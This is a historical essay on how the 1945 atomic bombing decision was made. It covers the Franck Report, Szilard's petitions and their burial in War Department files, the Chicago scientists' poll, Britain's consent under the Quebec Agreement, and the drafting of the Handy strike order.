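In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) hardly discussed the war with Japan. They first argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940. They thought controlling the world's uranium would also fail, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had some. Building more bombs than anyone else would not work because a larger stockpile offers no protection from a surprise attack, and a rival who felt outnumbered might be tempted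 to strike first. They concluded that only an international agreement with real inspection could prevent such an attack, and that the main obstacle to one was a lack of trust.

The scientists argued against a surprise attack because other countries would hardly trust a nation that secretly built an atomic bomb, suddenly used it, and then proposed to abolish such weapons. They suggested demonstrating the bomb "on the desert or a barren island" in front of representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States might still use the bomb, provided that its allies and its own public approved.

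The committee advised against even a demonstration if the government thought international control unlikely. It argued that the arms race would start "not later than the morning after" a demonstration and that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, so the United States should delay the race for as long as possible. The members recognised two weaknesses in this argument. Congress might not pay for further work on a weapon it had never seen, and other governments might already know about the project.

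The second weakness was worse than they realised, because Klaus Fuchs was giving the Soviet Union the design of the bomb that same month. Keeping the bomb hidden would probably have gained the United States little time. The argument about trust was stronger, because it didn't depend on the Russians' ignorance, but nobody could show that Stalin would have accepted inspectors after a demonstration on an island. The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Burr cites, observes that Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Russians. Byrnes hoped the shock would make them more cooperative, but Franck feared it would make them build their own bombs.

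Compton, who had commissioned the report, sent it to Stimson on 12 June with a covering memorandum. Burr says that Compton raised doubts about its recommendations but urged Stimson to study the report. Byers thinks Compton meant to blunt its effect, because he assured Stimson that the Scientific Panel, of which he was a member, would deal with it in a few days, and wrongly claimed that Franck's group had left out two important considerations. The panel's reply four days later rested largely on those two points.

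### The two petitions

By early July Szilard no longer expected to stop the attack. The Franck committee had argued from American interests, but Szilard now wanted scientists to go on record against the bomb on moral grounds. He circulated one petition on 3 July and a milder one on 17 July, which popular accounts often confuse.

In the first, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), fifty-nine signers at the Met Lab asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". They called the bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared the American raids on Japan to German raids on England, which Americans had condemned a few years earlier.

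Szilard also sent copies of the petition to other sites. In his covering letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he wrote that it was worth signing "however small the chance" of influencing events. He pointed out that many of the scientists blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although Germans who protested had risked their lives and the scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

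Almost no chemists signed the first version of the petition, so Szilard went to their department to ask why. They told him that the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. He found this disturbing, and said none of them had considered that bombing an inhabited city might raise some other issue. This was unfair, since they could have thought about the deaths in the city and still concluded that a longer war would kill more people. Others told him they would sign a milder petition, so he rewrote it.

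In the 17 July version of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), the signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms "in detail" and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan refused, they asked him to make the decision himself, in the light of the moral responsibilities involved. They did not ask for a demonstration or for a warning that mentioned the bomb. They now conceded that the country might "in certain circumstances" be forced to use atomic bombs. Szilard had removed the sentence about annihilating cities and the comparison with the German raids from the earlier version, and added a passage arguing that the American lead brought an "obligation of restraint". Seventy people signed, including Szilard and more than a dozen chemists, so the softer wording probably won over some doubters.

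Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian-born physicist, took the petition to Oak Ridge. Gest, who was a young chemist there in 1945, went through the file in the National Archives decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he reports that he and at least 66 colleagues had signed a text of their own, which did ask the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it "without restriction". He counted about 152 signatures in all, including another 18 on a petition of 13 July. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Army officers stopped the petition's circulation at Oak Ridge on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable bomb.

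Nobody circulated the petition at Los Alamos, so the people building the bomb there had no chance to sign it. Edward Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating it by arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to meddle. Teller said he was ashamed of having listened, but Gest notes that Sherwin found evidence that Teller had agreed with Oppenheimer all along.

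### The poll

Compton also wanted to know what the Met Lab's scientists thought as a whole. At his suggestion Farrington Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, took a set of questions by hand to eight section chiefs, who showed them to people in their groups. Each voter put the number of the closest option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes:

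| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in the way militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost" to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an "experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, then a new opportunity for surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
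| 4. "Withhold military use", but demonstrate the weapons publicly by experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapons as secret as possible and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

Daniels left out the Argonne laboratory and the Patent Division and wrote that about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff had voted. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) gives the turnout as 150 out of 250.

The second option is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a harmless explosion that Japanese leaders could see, perhaps over a bay or empty country, or a real attack on one military target, followed by a pause. The wording favours an attack, because Daniels's list contrasts a "military" demonstration with "experimental" ones and with "full use". Compton's position also suggests an attack. He wrote on 24 July that the second option matched his preference, but in June he had signed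 the Scientific Panel's statement that it saw no alternative to direct military use. If he meant a harmless explosion, he had changed his mind within six weeks. Many of the 69 voters may still have pictured something less violent than he did.

People have since used the ambiguity to reach the totals they wanted. Colonel Nichols added the first two options and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and found that 72% wanted a demonstration first. A post on the Antiwar.com blog, *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*, puts the share who wanted "a demonstration shot only" at over 80%. That is wrong on any reading, because only the 11% who chose the fourth option wanted a demonstration and no military use.

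Daniels's memorandum, as transcribed online, dates the vote to "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but that day was a Wednesday. *Stimson Memorandum to Truman*, a message of 30 July, gives 1 August as a Wednesday, and 18 July fell exactly two weeks earlier. The vote was probably on Thursday 12 July, the date historians usually give. If so, the scientists voted four days before the Trinity test, when nobody yet knew whether the plutonium bomb would work.

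### From Szilard to a War Department file

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House because he suspected officials would file it until the war was over. James Franck and several others said they would sign only if it went through regular channels. Szilard agreed, which he later regretted, but Franck's name isn't among the 70 signatures.

On 19 July Szilard gave the petition to Compton and asked him to forward it to the president through the War Department. Szilard had sealed a copy in an envelope that only the person authorised to open the president's mail was to open. Compton sent the papers and the poll results to Nichols on 24 July and urged him to hurry.

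Nichols passed the papers to Groves on 25 July, the date of the strike order. He recommended forwarding them to Truman "with the proper comments", because this would make it easier to control scientists with political ideas and keep them within "proper channels". He also assured Groves that, contrary to Szilard's hopes, the papers taken together generally supported the existing plans. Gest reads Nichols's letter as an attempt to mute the petition. Nichols did want to discount it, but he also recommended sending it to Truman, as Szilard had asked, and Groves ignored the recommendation.

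Groves kept the papers for a week, and no document explains why. A messenger took them to Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima.

Stimson was in Washington on 1 August, when Groves's messenger delivered the scientists' objections. The museum's account places both him and Truman in Europe that day, as does Gest at one point, though Gest writes elsewhere that Stimson returned on 30 July. In his diary for 1 August, reprinted by JF Ptak Science Books, Stimson described a long discussion at the War Department with George Harrison, Harvey Bundy and Groves about the official project history that became the Smyth Report. He wrote that its aim was to "backfire reckless statements by independent scientists" once the bomb had become public. He did not mention the petition in the entry.

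Truman was at the Potsdam conference, which lasted until 2 August, and he returned to the United States after Hiroshima had been destroyed. According to his diary for 10 August, published by the Truman Library, he landed at Norfolk, Virginia, on the evening of Tuesday 7 August.

Harrison put the papers in a secret file. In a May 1946 memorandum that Gest reproduces, Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, gave three reasons for not sending the petition to Truman: the proper authorities had already settled whether to use the bomb, the scientists had had an adequate chance to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country. Arneson did not say who had decided not to send it, and no record shows that Stimson read it.

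The first reason was true. The second was weak, since the panel had reported a month before Szilard's final version existed, and Compton was the only one of its four members who worked in Chicago. The third was an excuse. On 30 July Stimson had cabled Truman about the statement announcing the bomb and said he planned to send a copy by special courier the next day. The same courier could have carried the petition. Arneson also described the signers as urging Truman not to use the bomb "in the present war", which fits the first petition much better than the one he was filing.

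The envelope is still in the archive. Gest found it roughly torn open, with no mark showing that anyone at the White House had received it.

### What Groves did about Szilard

Groves had wanted Szilard out of the way since October 1942. When it looked as if Szilard might leave the project, Groves drafted a letter for Stimson to sign, asking the attorney general to intern him as an "enemy alien" for the rest of the war. Wellerstein, who prints the draft in *The plot against Leo Szilard* (2015), says Groves never sent it because Compton and Szilard reached an agreement. Groves had agents follow Szilard instead. By June 1943 they had learned so little that security officials suggested stopping. Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", since one letter or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information.

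On 1 June 1945, within days of the visit to Byrnes, Groves had a memorandum drawn up describing Szilard as "untrustworthy and uncooperative" and stating that the project had kept him on at a large salary "solely for security reasons". On 4 July, the day after the first petition, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asking what Szilard had said when they met in Washington in 1943. Dannen, who published the letters as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, explains that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if he had given away secrets. Cherwell replied on 12 July that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had refused to discuss a technical point even with Cherwell, his former employer at Oxford, and had talked mostly about preventing an arms race.

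Groves found no espionage by Szilard, and his agents failed to detect Fuchs's spying. Groves may have sincerely suspected Szilard in 1942, when he hardly knew him. But by July 1945 he had nearly three years of reports that showed no spying, and the timing of his letter to Cherwell suggests that he wanted evidence against a critic.

The other signers had less fame to protect them. The archive holds two undated lists of their names, jobs and, in many cases, the dates they left the project. Dannen thinks that officials drew them up in late 1945 and late 1946. The lists mark each signer "Important" or "Not Important", and Dannen concludes that their purpose was retaliation. That is reasonable to suspect, but the lists alone don't prove it, because an official could also have used them to judge how much embarrassment the petition might cause. The museum says that few signers continued in weapons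 work after the war, and that many could not get clearance while others no longer wanted to do it. The evidence is clearer for Szilard, because the Department of Energy says he failed to get a post at the new Argonne National Laboratory largely because of Groves's influence.

Groves also kept the petition secret. After Hiroshima, Szilard told the responsible officer in Chicago that he was going to declassify it, heard no objection and did so. Later in August he told the White House that he meant to publish it. Groves then wanted it reclassified. An intelligence officer wrote to Szilard on 27 August that he could not know Groves's reasons, but supposed that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The officer stamped this letter "Secret" as well. Szilard complained two days later that the Manhattan District's definition of a secret included anything that might injure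 the "prestige" of a government activity.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the poll in February 1948, but the petition stayed secret until 1957. A stamp on Szilard's copy of *A Petition to the President of the United States* shows that the Atomic Energy Commission declassified it on 23 July that year. The public did not learn how the petition had travelled through the War Department until 1963, when Knebel and Bailey published their article after a two-year clearance process.

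### Would it have changed anything?

Stimson would have learned little from the petition, because he had read or heard the main objections by the end of June. Harrison had summarised the Franck Report's arguments for him on 26 June and reminded him that some of the scientists objected to military use. Bard's memorandum followed two days later. Stimson still approved the strike order.

Truman had heard less of the dissent, but Szilard had already put his case to Byrnes, the adviser Truman relied on most in these matters, and had not persuaded him. According to Knebel and Bailey, one of the few opposing statements that apparently reached Truman was a letter from O. C. Brewster, who had worked on atomic production and wrote that "this thing must not be permitted to exist on earth". There is no sign that the letter affected Truman. His advisers could also have answered Szilard with the fact that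 many of the project's scientists favoured using the bomb in some form.

Truman could also easily have decided that he had met the petition's first condition. If Groves had sent the petition on as soon as Nichols gave it to him, it would have reached Potsdam at about the time of the declaration of 26 July, in which the Allies published terms that Japan did not accept. Szilard would have objected, with good reason, that terms which did not mention the emperor were not "in detail", but Truman had just rejected that argument from Stimson.

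A meeting with Truman might have done more than the petition, especially in June. Truman wrote at Potsdam that the target would be "a purely military one", and a physicist could have told him what one bomb would do to a city. The final petition could not have conveyed this as well, because Szilard had cut the 3 July version's sentence about the annihilation of cities to win more signatures.

The poll, which was in the same bundle, might have been more useful to Truman than the petition. The largest group of voters wanted a pause after the first bomb so that Japan could surrender before the next, which the military plan did not include. The strike order let the Air Forces drop further bombs as they became ready, and the second fell on Nagasaki three days after the first. Truman was willing to halt the bombing, and did so on 10 August after Japan had offered to surrender. If he had seen the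 poll at Potsdam, he would have had a reason to consider a pause after Hiroshima, though he would have had to change a plan that Stimson had just approved.

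## Did Britain have a real say in the bomb's use?

Szilard and the other signers could only petition Truman, but the Quebec Agreement gave the British government a formal right to be asked before the bomb was used. Britain gave its consent a month before Hiroshima, and hardly anyone in the British government knew about it.

### The promise at Quebec

Churchill approved a British bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, in August 1941. He wrote at the time that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. American work soon overtook the British project, and on 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to pool the two efforts.

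The agreement, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has five articles. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against third parties "without each other's consent", and not to tell third parties about it unless both agreed. Churchill gave up any claim to industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair. The last article set up the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members (Stimson, Bush and Conant), two British and one Canadian.

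Roosevelt and Churchill's consent clause did not specify who would give consent, how long before an attack one government had to ask the other, or what it had to reveal about its plans. The committee could settle disputes about what the agreement meant, but Stimson, its chairman in 1945, was also the US Secretary of War, in charge of building the bomb.

### The note at Hyde Park

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a short record usually called the Hyde Park aide-mémoire. In it they rejected Bohr's proposal and raised the possibility of using the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration", but they made no arrangements for that consideration. They added that the Japanese "should be warned that this bombardment will be repeated until they surrender", which does not clearly require a warning before the first bomb. They also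 promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it, the commitment Churchill most wanted.

Roosevelt told almost nobody in Washington about the note. Ruane writes in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war* that Roosevelt told no one, which is slightly too strong. A marginal annotation on the British copy records that Admiral Leahy was given another copy to pass to Lord Cherwell, and the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting reports that Leahy's memoirs briefly mention the atomic discussion. But after Roosevelt's death the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document that a trusted officer had flown to Potsdam.

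Bush had already been shut out in a similar way. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, he complained that Roosevelt had given his conclusions on postwar relations while Cherwell was in the room, so Bush had no chance to explain what he thought American policy should be.

### Who knew in London

Churchill kept the subject to an even smaller circle. It included Cherwell; Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington; and Sir John Anderson, the chancellor of the exchequer, who also ran the British atomic project. In March 1944 Anderson asked Churchill to inform the War Cabinet, the service ministers and the chiefs of staff. Churchill refused and wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?"

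Clement Attlee, who succeeded Churchill as prime minister during the Potsdam Conference, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, was much better informed, because Churchill had sent him a copy of the Quebec Agreement the day it was signed, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

The few Britons who knew about the bomb had serious doubts. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) shows from the British archives that Anderson, Cherwell and Halifax all worried about using it without diplomatic preparation. They thought a sudden attack would make it harder to persuade the Soviet Union to trust Britain and the United States with an atomic monopoly, so they wanted to discuss the bomb's use and its international control together.

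Hymans also disputes the usual picture of Niels Bohr as a lone campaigner. Anderson had encouraged Bohr's interest in international control, Halifax's embassy helped him work out his argument, and Cherwell went with him to see Churchill on 16 May 1944. Bohr said afterwards that Churchill "scolded us like two schoolboys". Anderson's circle then helped Bohr get a meeting with Roosevelt in August, hoping the president would raise the subject with Churchill. After the two leaders rejected the idea at Hyde Park, the same officials stopped helping him. In July 1945 Anderson decided to keep Bohr in London "until after the weapon has been used", and officials told Bohr there were difficulties arranging his flight to America.

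### How Britain consented

On 30 April 1945, five days after Truman's first full briefing, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, warned London that the Americans would soon need to know Britain's views on using the bomb. On 2 May Anderson asked Churchill for his comments. Hymans describes their exchange as a minor one about the proper form for British consent.

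Churchill took nearly three weeks to send a short reply. Ruane reports that the leaders of the British project had urged him to raise the question of consultation with Truman, but that he preferred to trust the Americans to keep Roosevelt's promises. His reply came on 21 May, and Anderson drafted instructions for Wilson the same day. Churchill returned them on 18 June with minor changes. Wilson asked for final confirmation on 28 June. According to Hymans, Churchill initialled Wilson's note on 1 July, but Ruane dates his approval to 2 July, citing an annotation connected with Anderson's minute of 29 June. Hymans and Ruane may be describing different papers.

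On 21 June, while London was still settling its instructions, the Interim Committee recommended revoking the consent clause. Three of its members, Stimson, Bush and George Harrison, were at the Pentagon on the morning of 4 July when Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee that the British government "concurred in the use of the T. A. weapon against Japan". He added that Churchill might wish to discuss the matter with Truman at Potsdam. The Combined Policy Committee "took note" that the two governments had agreed.

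Britain attached no conditions to its consent. Wilson's recorded statement did not mention a city, a date, a warning or the number of bombs, and Hymans notes that the consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further targets. William Penney had sat on the Target Committee, but as a project scientist, not as a representative of the British government. Halifax, a guest at the 4 July meeting, had suggested to Stimson on his own initiative that Japan be given 48 hours' warning, but the published extracts from the minutes do not record him suggesting it that morning.

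The committee then discussed the Soviet Union. Stimson said he had advised Truman to watch the atmosphere at Potsdam and, if Stalin seemed frank about other questions, to tell him that the United States was working on an atomic weapon and would soon try to use it.

### Why Churchill did not object

Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, attributed Britain's easy consent to its weakness. The Americans dominated the war against Japan, and British leaders hoped that if they were agreeable, they would be allowed to share in atomic work afterwards. Other historians, including Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union and was therefore glad to see it used.

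Hymans rejects both explanations. Ehrman took the silence of the British chiefs of staff as deference to the Americans, but Churchill had not told them enough to form an opinion. Churchill also did not act as if he were resigned to having no influence in the Pacific, since he urged Truman on 18 July to soften the demand for unconditional surrender. Hymans thinks Churchill did not understand how much the bomb would change international politics until he read the full report on the Trinity test on 22 July, nearly three weeks after consenting to the bomb's use. Churchill wanted the joint project mainly because it brought the two countries closer together, and he hoped they would eventually share citizenship.

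The timing supports Hymans, since Churchill made his best-known remarks about the bomb's power after he read the report. They include "we can just blot out Moscow", which Sir Alan Brooke, the head of the British Army, recorded in his diary. But Hymans relies too much on the slow replies in May and June, when Churchill was also dealing with the German surrender and then an election. He also gives little weight to a draft letter of March 1945, in which Churchill wanted to keep atomic secrets from France and Russia because "even six months will make a difference" in a "show-down". Churchill removed his most important claims about the bomb's value before sending the letter, but he had evidently begun to think of it as more than a large explosive. Hymans is more convincing on the narrower point that Churchill did not treat the consent itself as a major decision.

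Churchill later claimed a larger part in the decision to use the bomb. On 16 August 1945 he told Parliament that it "was taken by President Truman and myself at Potsdam". This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in his 1953 history of the war, that whether to use the bomb "was never even an issue". Wilson had delivered Britain's consent almost two weeks before the conference opened. Churchill may well have confirmed his agreement to Truman at Potsdam, as Hymans accepts, but by then Britain had little left to decide.

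He was less comfortable in private. In 1946 he told Anderson and Lord Mountbatten that God might ask him why he had used the bomb, and that he would answer by asking why God had released the knowledge while mankind was "raging in furious battles". Anderson replied, "You cannot accuse your judges."

### Was it a veto?

On paper, Britain did have a say, because the Quebec Agreement required its consent. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from President and the Bomb, cites the consent clause as evidence that the United States had not yet reserved the decision for its president alone. If Churchill had refused, Truman would have had to break Roosevelt's promise or change his plans.

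Ruane considers the American request for consent "more a diplomatic courtesy than acknowledgement of an obligation", and says Britain was approving plans the Americans had already made. British officials had learned through a back channel that the Quebec Agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successor. Ruane is probably right about the American attitude, since the Interim Committee wanted to be rid of the consent clause. But the plans were less settled than he suggests. When Britain consented on 4 July, nobody had tested the plutonium bomb, Nagasaki was not on the target list, and the Allies had not agreed on the terms they would offer Japan.

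At Yalta in February, Churchill had suggested to Roosevelt that some softening of unconditional surrender might save a year or more of war. He raised it again with Truman on 18 July, two weeks after Britain had consented to the bomb's use without conditions, and Truman answered that the Japanese had no military honour left after Pearl Harbor. Churchill could have made his consent depend on a serious discussion of the emperor's future. Truman might still have refused, but Britain would have been asking while the Americans still needed its consent.

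That kind of bargaining was risky for Britain, which had put its atomic work into a project on American soil and counted on American goodwill for a share of the knowledge after the war. Hymans himself finds it hard to imagine Britain stopping a determined American government. He thinks Anderson and his colleagues had a better chance of influencing Washington in 1944, before American officials had made up their minds. That seems plausible, because Bush and Conant were proposing a demonstration to Stimson in the same month that Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park. The two leaders' private dealings made it harder for officials with similar worries to work together.

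Britain's right of consent gave Churchill little real say, because he did not know the plan and could not risk a quarrel with the Americans. He was partly responsible for his ignorance, since he could have asked which cities they meant to bomb, and told his chiefs of staff and Foreign Office enough to advise him. After the war, the Foreign Office's experts on Asia strongly criticised the attacks for making the occupation of Japan harder, an objection Churchill could have heard beforehand. It might not have changed his answer, since he became more enthusiastic about the bomb when he finally learned how powerful it was.

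### How the clause ended

In November 1945 Groves and Anderson drew up a paper to replace the Quebec Agreement completely, according to later minutes of the Combined Policy Committee. By February 1946 a subcommittee's draft required only "prior consultation" before either country used the bomb. *President and the Bomb* treats this as weakening the promise, but the draft apparently never took effect. Arneson, in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State*, explains that the talks broke down that April, partly because the Americans thought any new arrangement would have to be registered with the United Nations. The old secret clause therefore stayed in place for almost two more years.

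Leading senators were "very disturbed" by the clause and pressed the State Department to end it. Britain gave up its right of consent under the modus vivendi, an arrangement of 7 January 1948. The Americans also obtained all the uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years and most of Britain's stockpile of about 3,200 tons, although the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any of it. In return Britain got a limited exchange of information. In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told Congress's atomic energy committee that this exchange was "heavily loaded in our favor" and that "embarrassing political provisions" such as the one about the bomb were gone.

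Britain felt the loss of the clause in 1950, during the Korean War. On 30 November Truman's answers at a press conference gave the impression that he was considering using the bomb in China, and Attlee went to Washington to see him. American officials expected Attlee to ask to be consulted, and probably to ask that the bomb be used only with Britain's agreement. They thought Britain strongly opposed using it in China. Attlee might have wanted to use the right of refusal that Britain's prime minister had not wanted to use in 1945, but Britain no longer had it.

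*Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) records that on 7 December Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good it "wasn't made any better by writing it down".

Truman's advisers had recommended that he make no commitment restricting the United States. The next day he left the meeting to discuss the communiqué with several of them, and Gordon Arneson, formerly the Interim Committee's secretary, drafted two sentences to replace the promise. In them, Truman said he hoped that world conditions would never call for the bomb, and expressed a "desire to keep the Prime Minister at all times informed" of developments that might change the situation. Attlee accepted the new wording. American officials later asked the British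 to delete Truman's original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own.

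## Who wrote and approved the order to drop the bombs?

Three weeks after Britain gave its consent, the War Department issued the order to drop the atomic bombs on Japan. The order was a letter of about one page, dated 25 July 1945, from General Thomas Handy, the Army's acting chief of staff, to General Carl Spaatz, the new air commander in the Pacific. Groves wrote it and Stimson and Marshall approved it, but Truman never approved it in writing.

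### The four clauses

*Official Bombing Order, July 25, 1945* (Handy, 1945) directed the 509th Composite Group, the unit that had trained for the attack, to "deliver its first special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki. The word "atomic" does not appear in the order. The group was to drop the bomb as soon "after about 3 August 1945" as the weather let the crew aim by eye. Extra aircraft would carry War Department observers, who were to stay several miles from the explosion.

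Handy did not rank the four cities, although the Department of Energy describes them as listed in order of preference. He left the choice of city and day to the commanders in the Pacific. General Arnold had asked for this at Potsdam, according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. He wanted Spaatz to have as much latitude as possible because so much depended on the weather.

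Even the date was flexible. Groves told Freed that such wording let commanders act three or four days early or late. He recalled a cable of about 30 July in which his deputy, General Farrell, reported that he and General Curtis LeMay, Spaatz's chief of staff, understood they could drop the bomb on the 31st. Groves said they were right and that historians had read too much into the date.

The second clause, the most open-ended, directed the group to drop additional bombs on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Groves did not specify a number of bombs, an interval between them, or a pause in which Japan could respond. On 30 July he sent Marshall a delivery schedule that, according to Burr, forecast more than ten weapons by the end of November. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *Why Nagasaki?* that the order distinguishes only between the first bomb and "additional bombs".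 The attack on Nagasaki therefore needed no new authorisation from Washington.

The commanders did need further instructions to bomb any other city. Groves recalled that Spaatz asked to add Tokyo, probably after Hiroshima, and that Washington refused. Groves explained that the war seemed nearly over and that he had thought it unwise to destroy the emperor's palace.

The third clause, the only one to mention the president, dealt with publicity. Only Stimson and Truman could discuss the use of the weapon, commanders could not issue communiqués without specific permission, and the War Department had to clear every news story. Groves said he wanted to prevent embarrassing remarks, such as the talk of Admiral William Halsey riding through Tokyo on a white horse.

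In the last clause, Handy wrote that the secretary of war and the chief of staff had directed and approved the order. He asked Spaatz to hand-deliver copies to General Douglas MacArthur and Admiral Chester Nimitz, the senior Army and Navy commanders in the Pacific, "for their information".

Handy did not tell Spaatz to choose a military objective or to spare civilians. In his journal for the same day, which is among Wellerstein's documents, Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to make "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" the target, and not women and children. If Stimson passed this on, Groves did not put it in the order. The order also did not cover what Spaatz should do if Japan offered to surrender before 3 August, although the Allies were about to demand Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration.

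### What the commanders decided

Colonel Tibbets, who led the 509th, drafted the detailed attack order in a few minutes early on 1 August, according to the Nuclear Museum. Little Boy was ready that day, but a typhoon near Japan delayed the mission. The Twentieth Air Force issued its field order on 2 August, with Hiroshima as the first target, Kokura second and Nagasaki third. LeMay was to judge when the weather was good enough. Tibbets would make the final choice of city in the air, using reports from planes flying ahead, and would bring the bomb back if cloud covered all three.

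These officers had wide discretion but knew little about where their authority came from. Even after the surrender, Spaatz's headquarters reported that "little is known at this level of the authority" and supposed that it had come from "approximately the Big Three", meaning Truman, Stalin and the British prime minister. The official Air Force history quotes this report and attributes the officers' ignorance to the project's secrecy, which had led its managers to bypass the normal chain of command.

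### Three days of drafting

Spaatz wanted a written order before he used the bomb. Burr writes that the top air commanders apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first atomic attacks on cities, and so sought formal authorisation from Marshall, who was at Potsdam. On 22 July Marshall asked Handy for a draft. Groves wrote one, and Handy cabled it to Potsdam on 24 July. Marshall replied the next day, "S/W [secretary of war] approves Groves directive", in a cable quoted in President and the Bomb. Handy signed the order that day in Marshall's absence.

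Groves may have drafted a version much earlier. He remembered including a one-page draft order in the plan he showed Stimson at the end of May, along with a map of Japan cut out of an old magazine, but he could have been confusing this plan with the papers he prepared in July. Either way, Groves both ran the factories that made the bombs and wrote the order to use them. Under the order, bombs would be dropped "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so the pace of the bombing depended on how quickly his own project produced them.

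Official accounts often say that Truman also approved the order. The Department of Energy calls it "approved by President Truman", and a note in its *Handy to Spaatz, National Archives (July 25, 1945)* adds that Truman "of course, provided the ultimate authorization". The order itself doesn't support this, since Handy cited only Stimson and Marshall. *President and the Bomb* is probably right to describe Truman's part as verbal, informal assent to plans already under way. Stimson discussed the bomb with Truman on 24 July and could easily have mentioned the order, but the passages historians usually quote from Stimson's diary concern Kyoto and when bombs would be ready.

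### "Release when ready"

One handwritten note by Truman that looks like the missing approval was a reply about the public statement announcing the bomb. On 30 July Stimson, by then back in Washington, cabled him a draft of the statement, revised to take account of the Trinity test and the Potsdam Declaration. Stimson wanted it ready by 1 August because work on the bomb was moving so fast. Truman wrote on the back of the message: "suggestions approved Release when ready but not sooner than August 2".

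Truman's note answered a question about a press statement, but people sometimes mistake it for the order to drop the bomb, as Prologue Magazine's *'Release When Ready'* (2005) explains. The mistake is easy to make because aircrews also "release" bombs, and Truman wrote the note a week before Hiroshima. He chose 2 August because the Potsdam Conference would be over by then. The White House issued the statement sixteen hours after the attack on Hiroshima.

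The note shows that Truman knew an attack was close and did not object. Prologue Magazine goes too far, however, in calling it "an implied final approval" for using the bomb. Spaatz had received his order five days earlier and had reached Guam on 29 July, and nothing in the order required him to wait for the president to approve a press statement.

### Truman's later account

Truman said that he gave the order at sea, on his way home from Potsdam. James Cate, a historian working on the official Air Force history, wrote to him in December 1952 because the strike order was dated a day before the Potsdam Declaration, which made it look as if the government had decided to use the bomb without waiting for Japan's answer. Truman replied in January 1953 that the July order had been necessary "to set the military wheels in motion", but that he had made the final decision in the middle of the Atlantic.

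*The Army Air Forces in World War II* accepts this and places the final decision on 2 or 3 August. Miscamble (2012), in *Hiroshima, the Japanese, and the Soviets*, points out that the final orders had gone out well before Truman began his journey. Miscamble's objection is strong, because Spaatz did not need a second order and Truman did not tell Cate how he had sent one or who had received it. Other parts of the letter are also unreliable. Truman remembered asking Stimson which cities were "devoted exclusively to war production" and Stimson naming Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but neither city was.

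Truman was right that he could still have stopped the attack, since a radio message to Guam would have been enough. Historians disagree about whether letting an order stand counts as a decision.

Groves gave a simpler explanation for the missing paper. In an interview with Freed, excerpted by Wellerstein, he complained that recent writers expected "a formal paper" in which the president named a place and a date. "That is not the way it was done," he said. But he insisted that the decision was Truman's, and that if Truman had said no, "that would have ended it".

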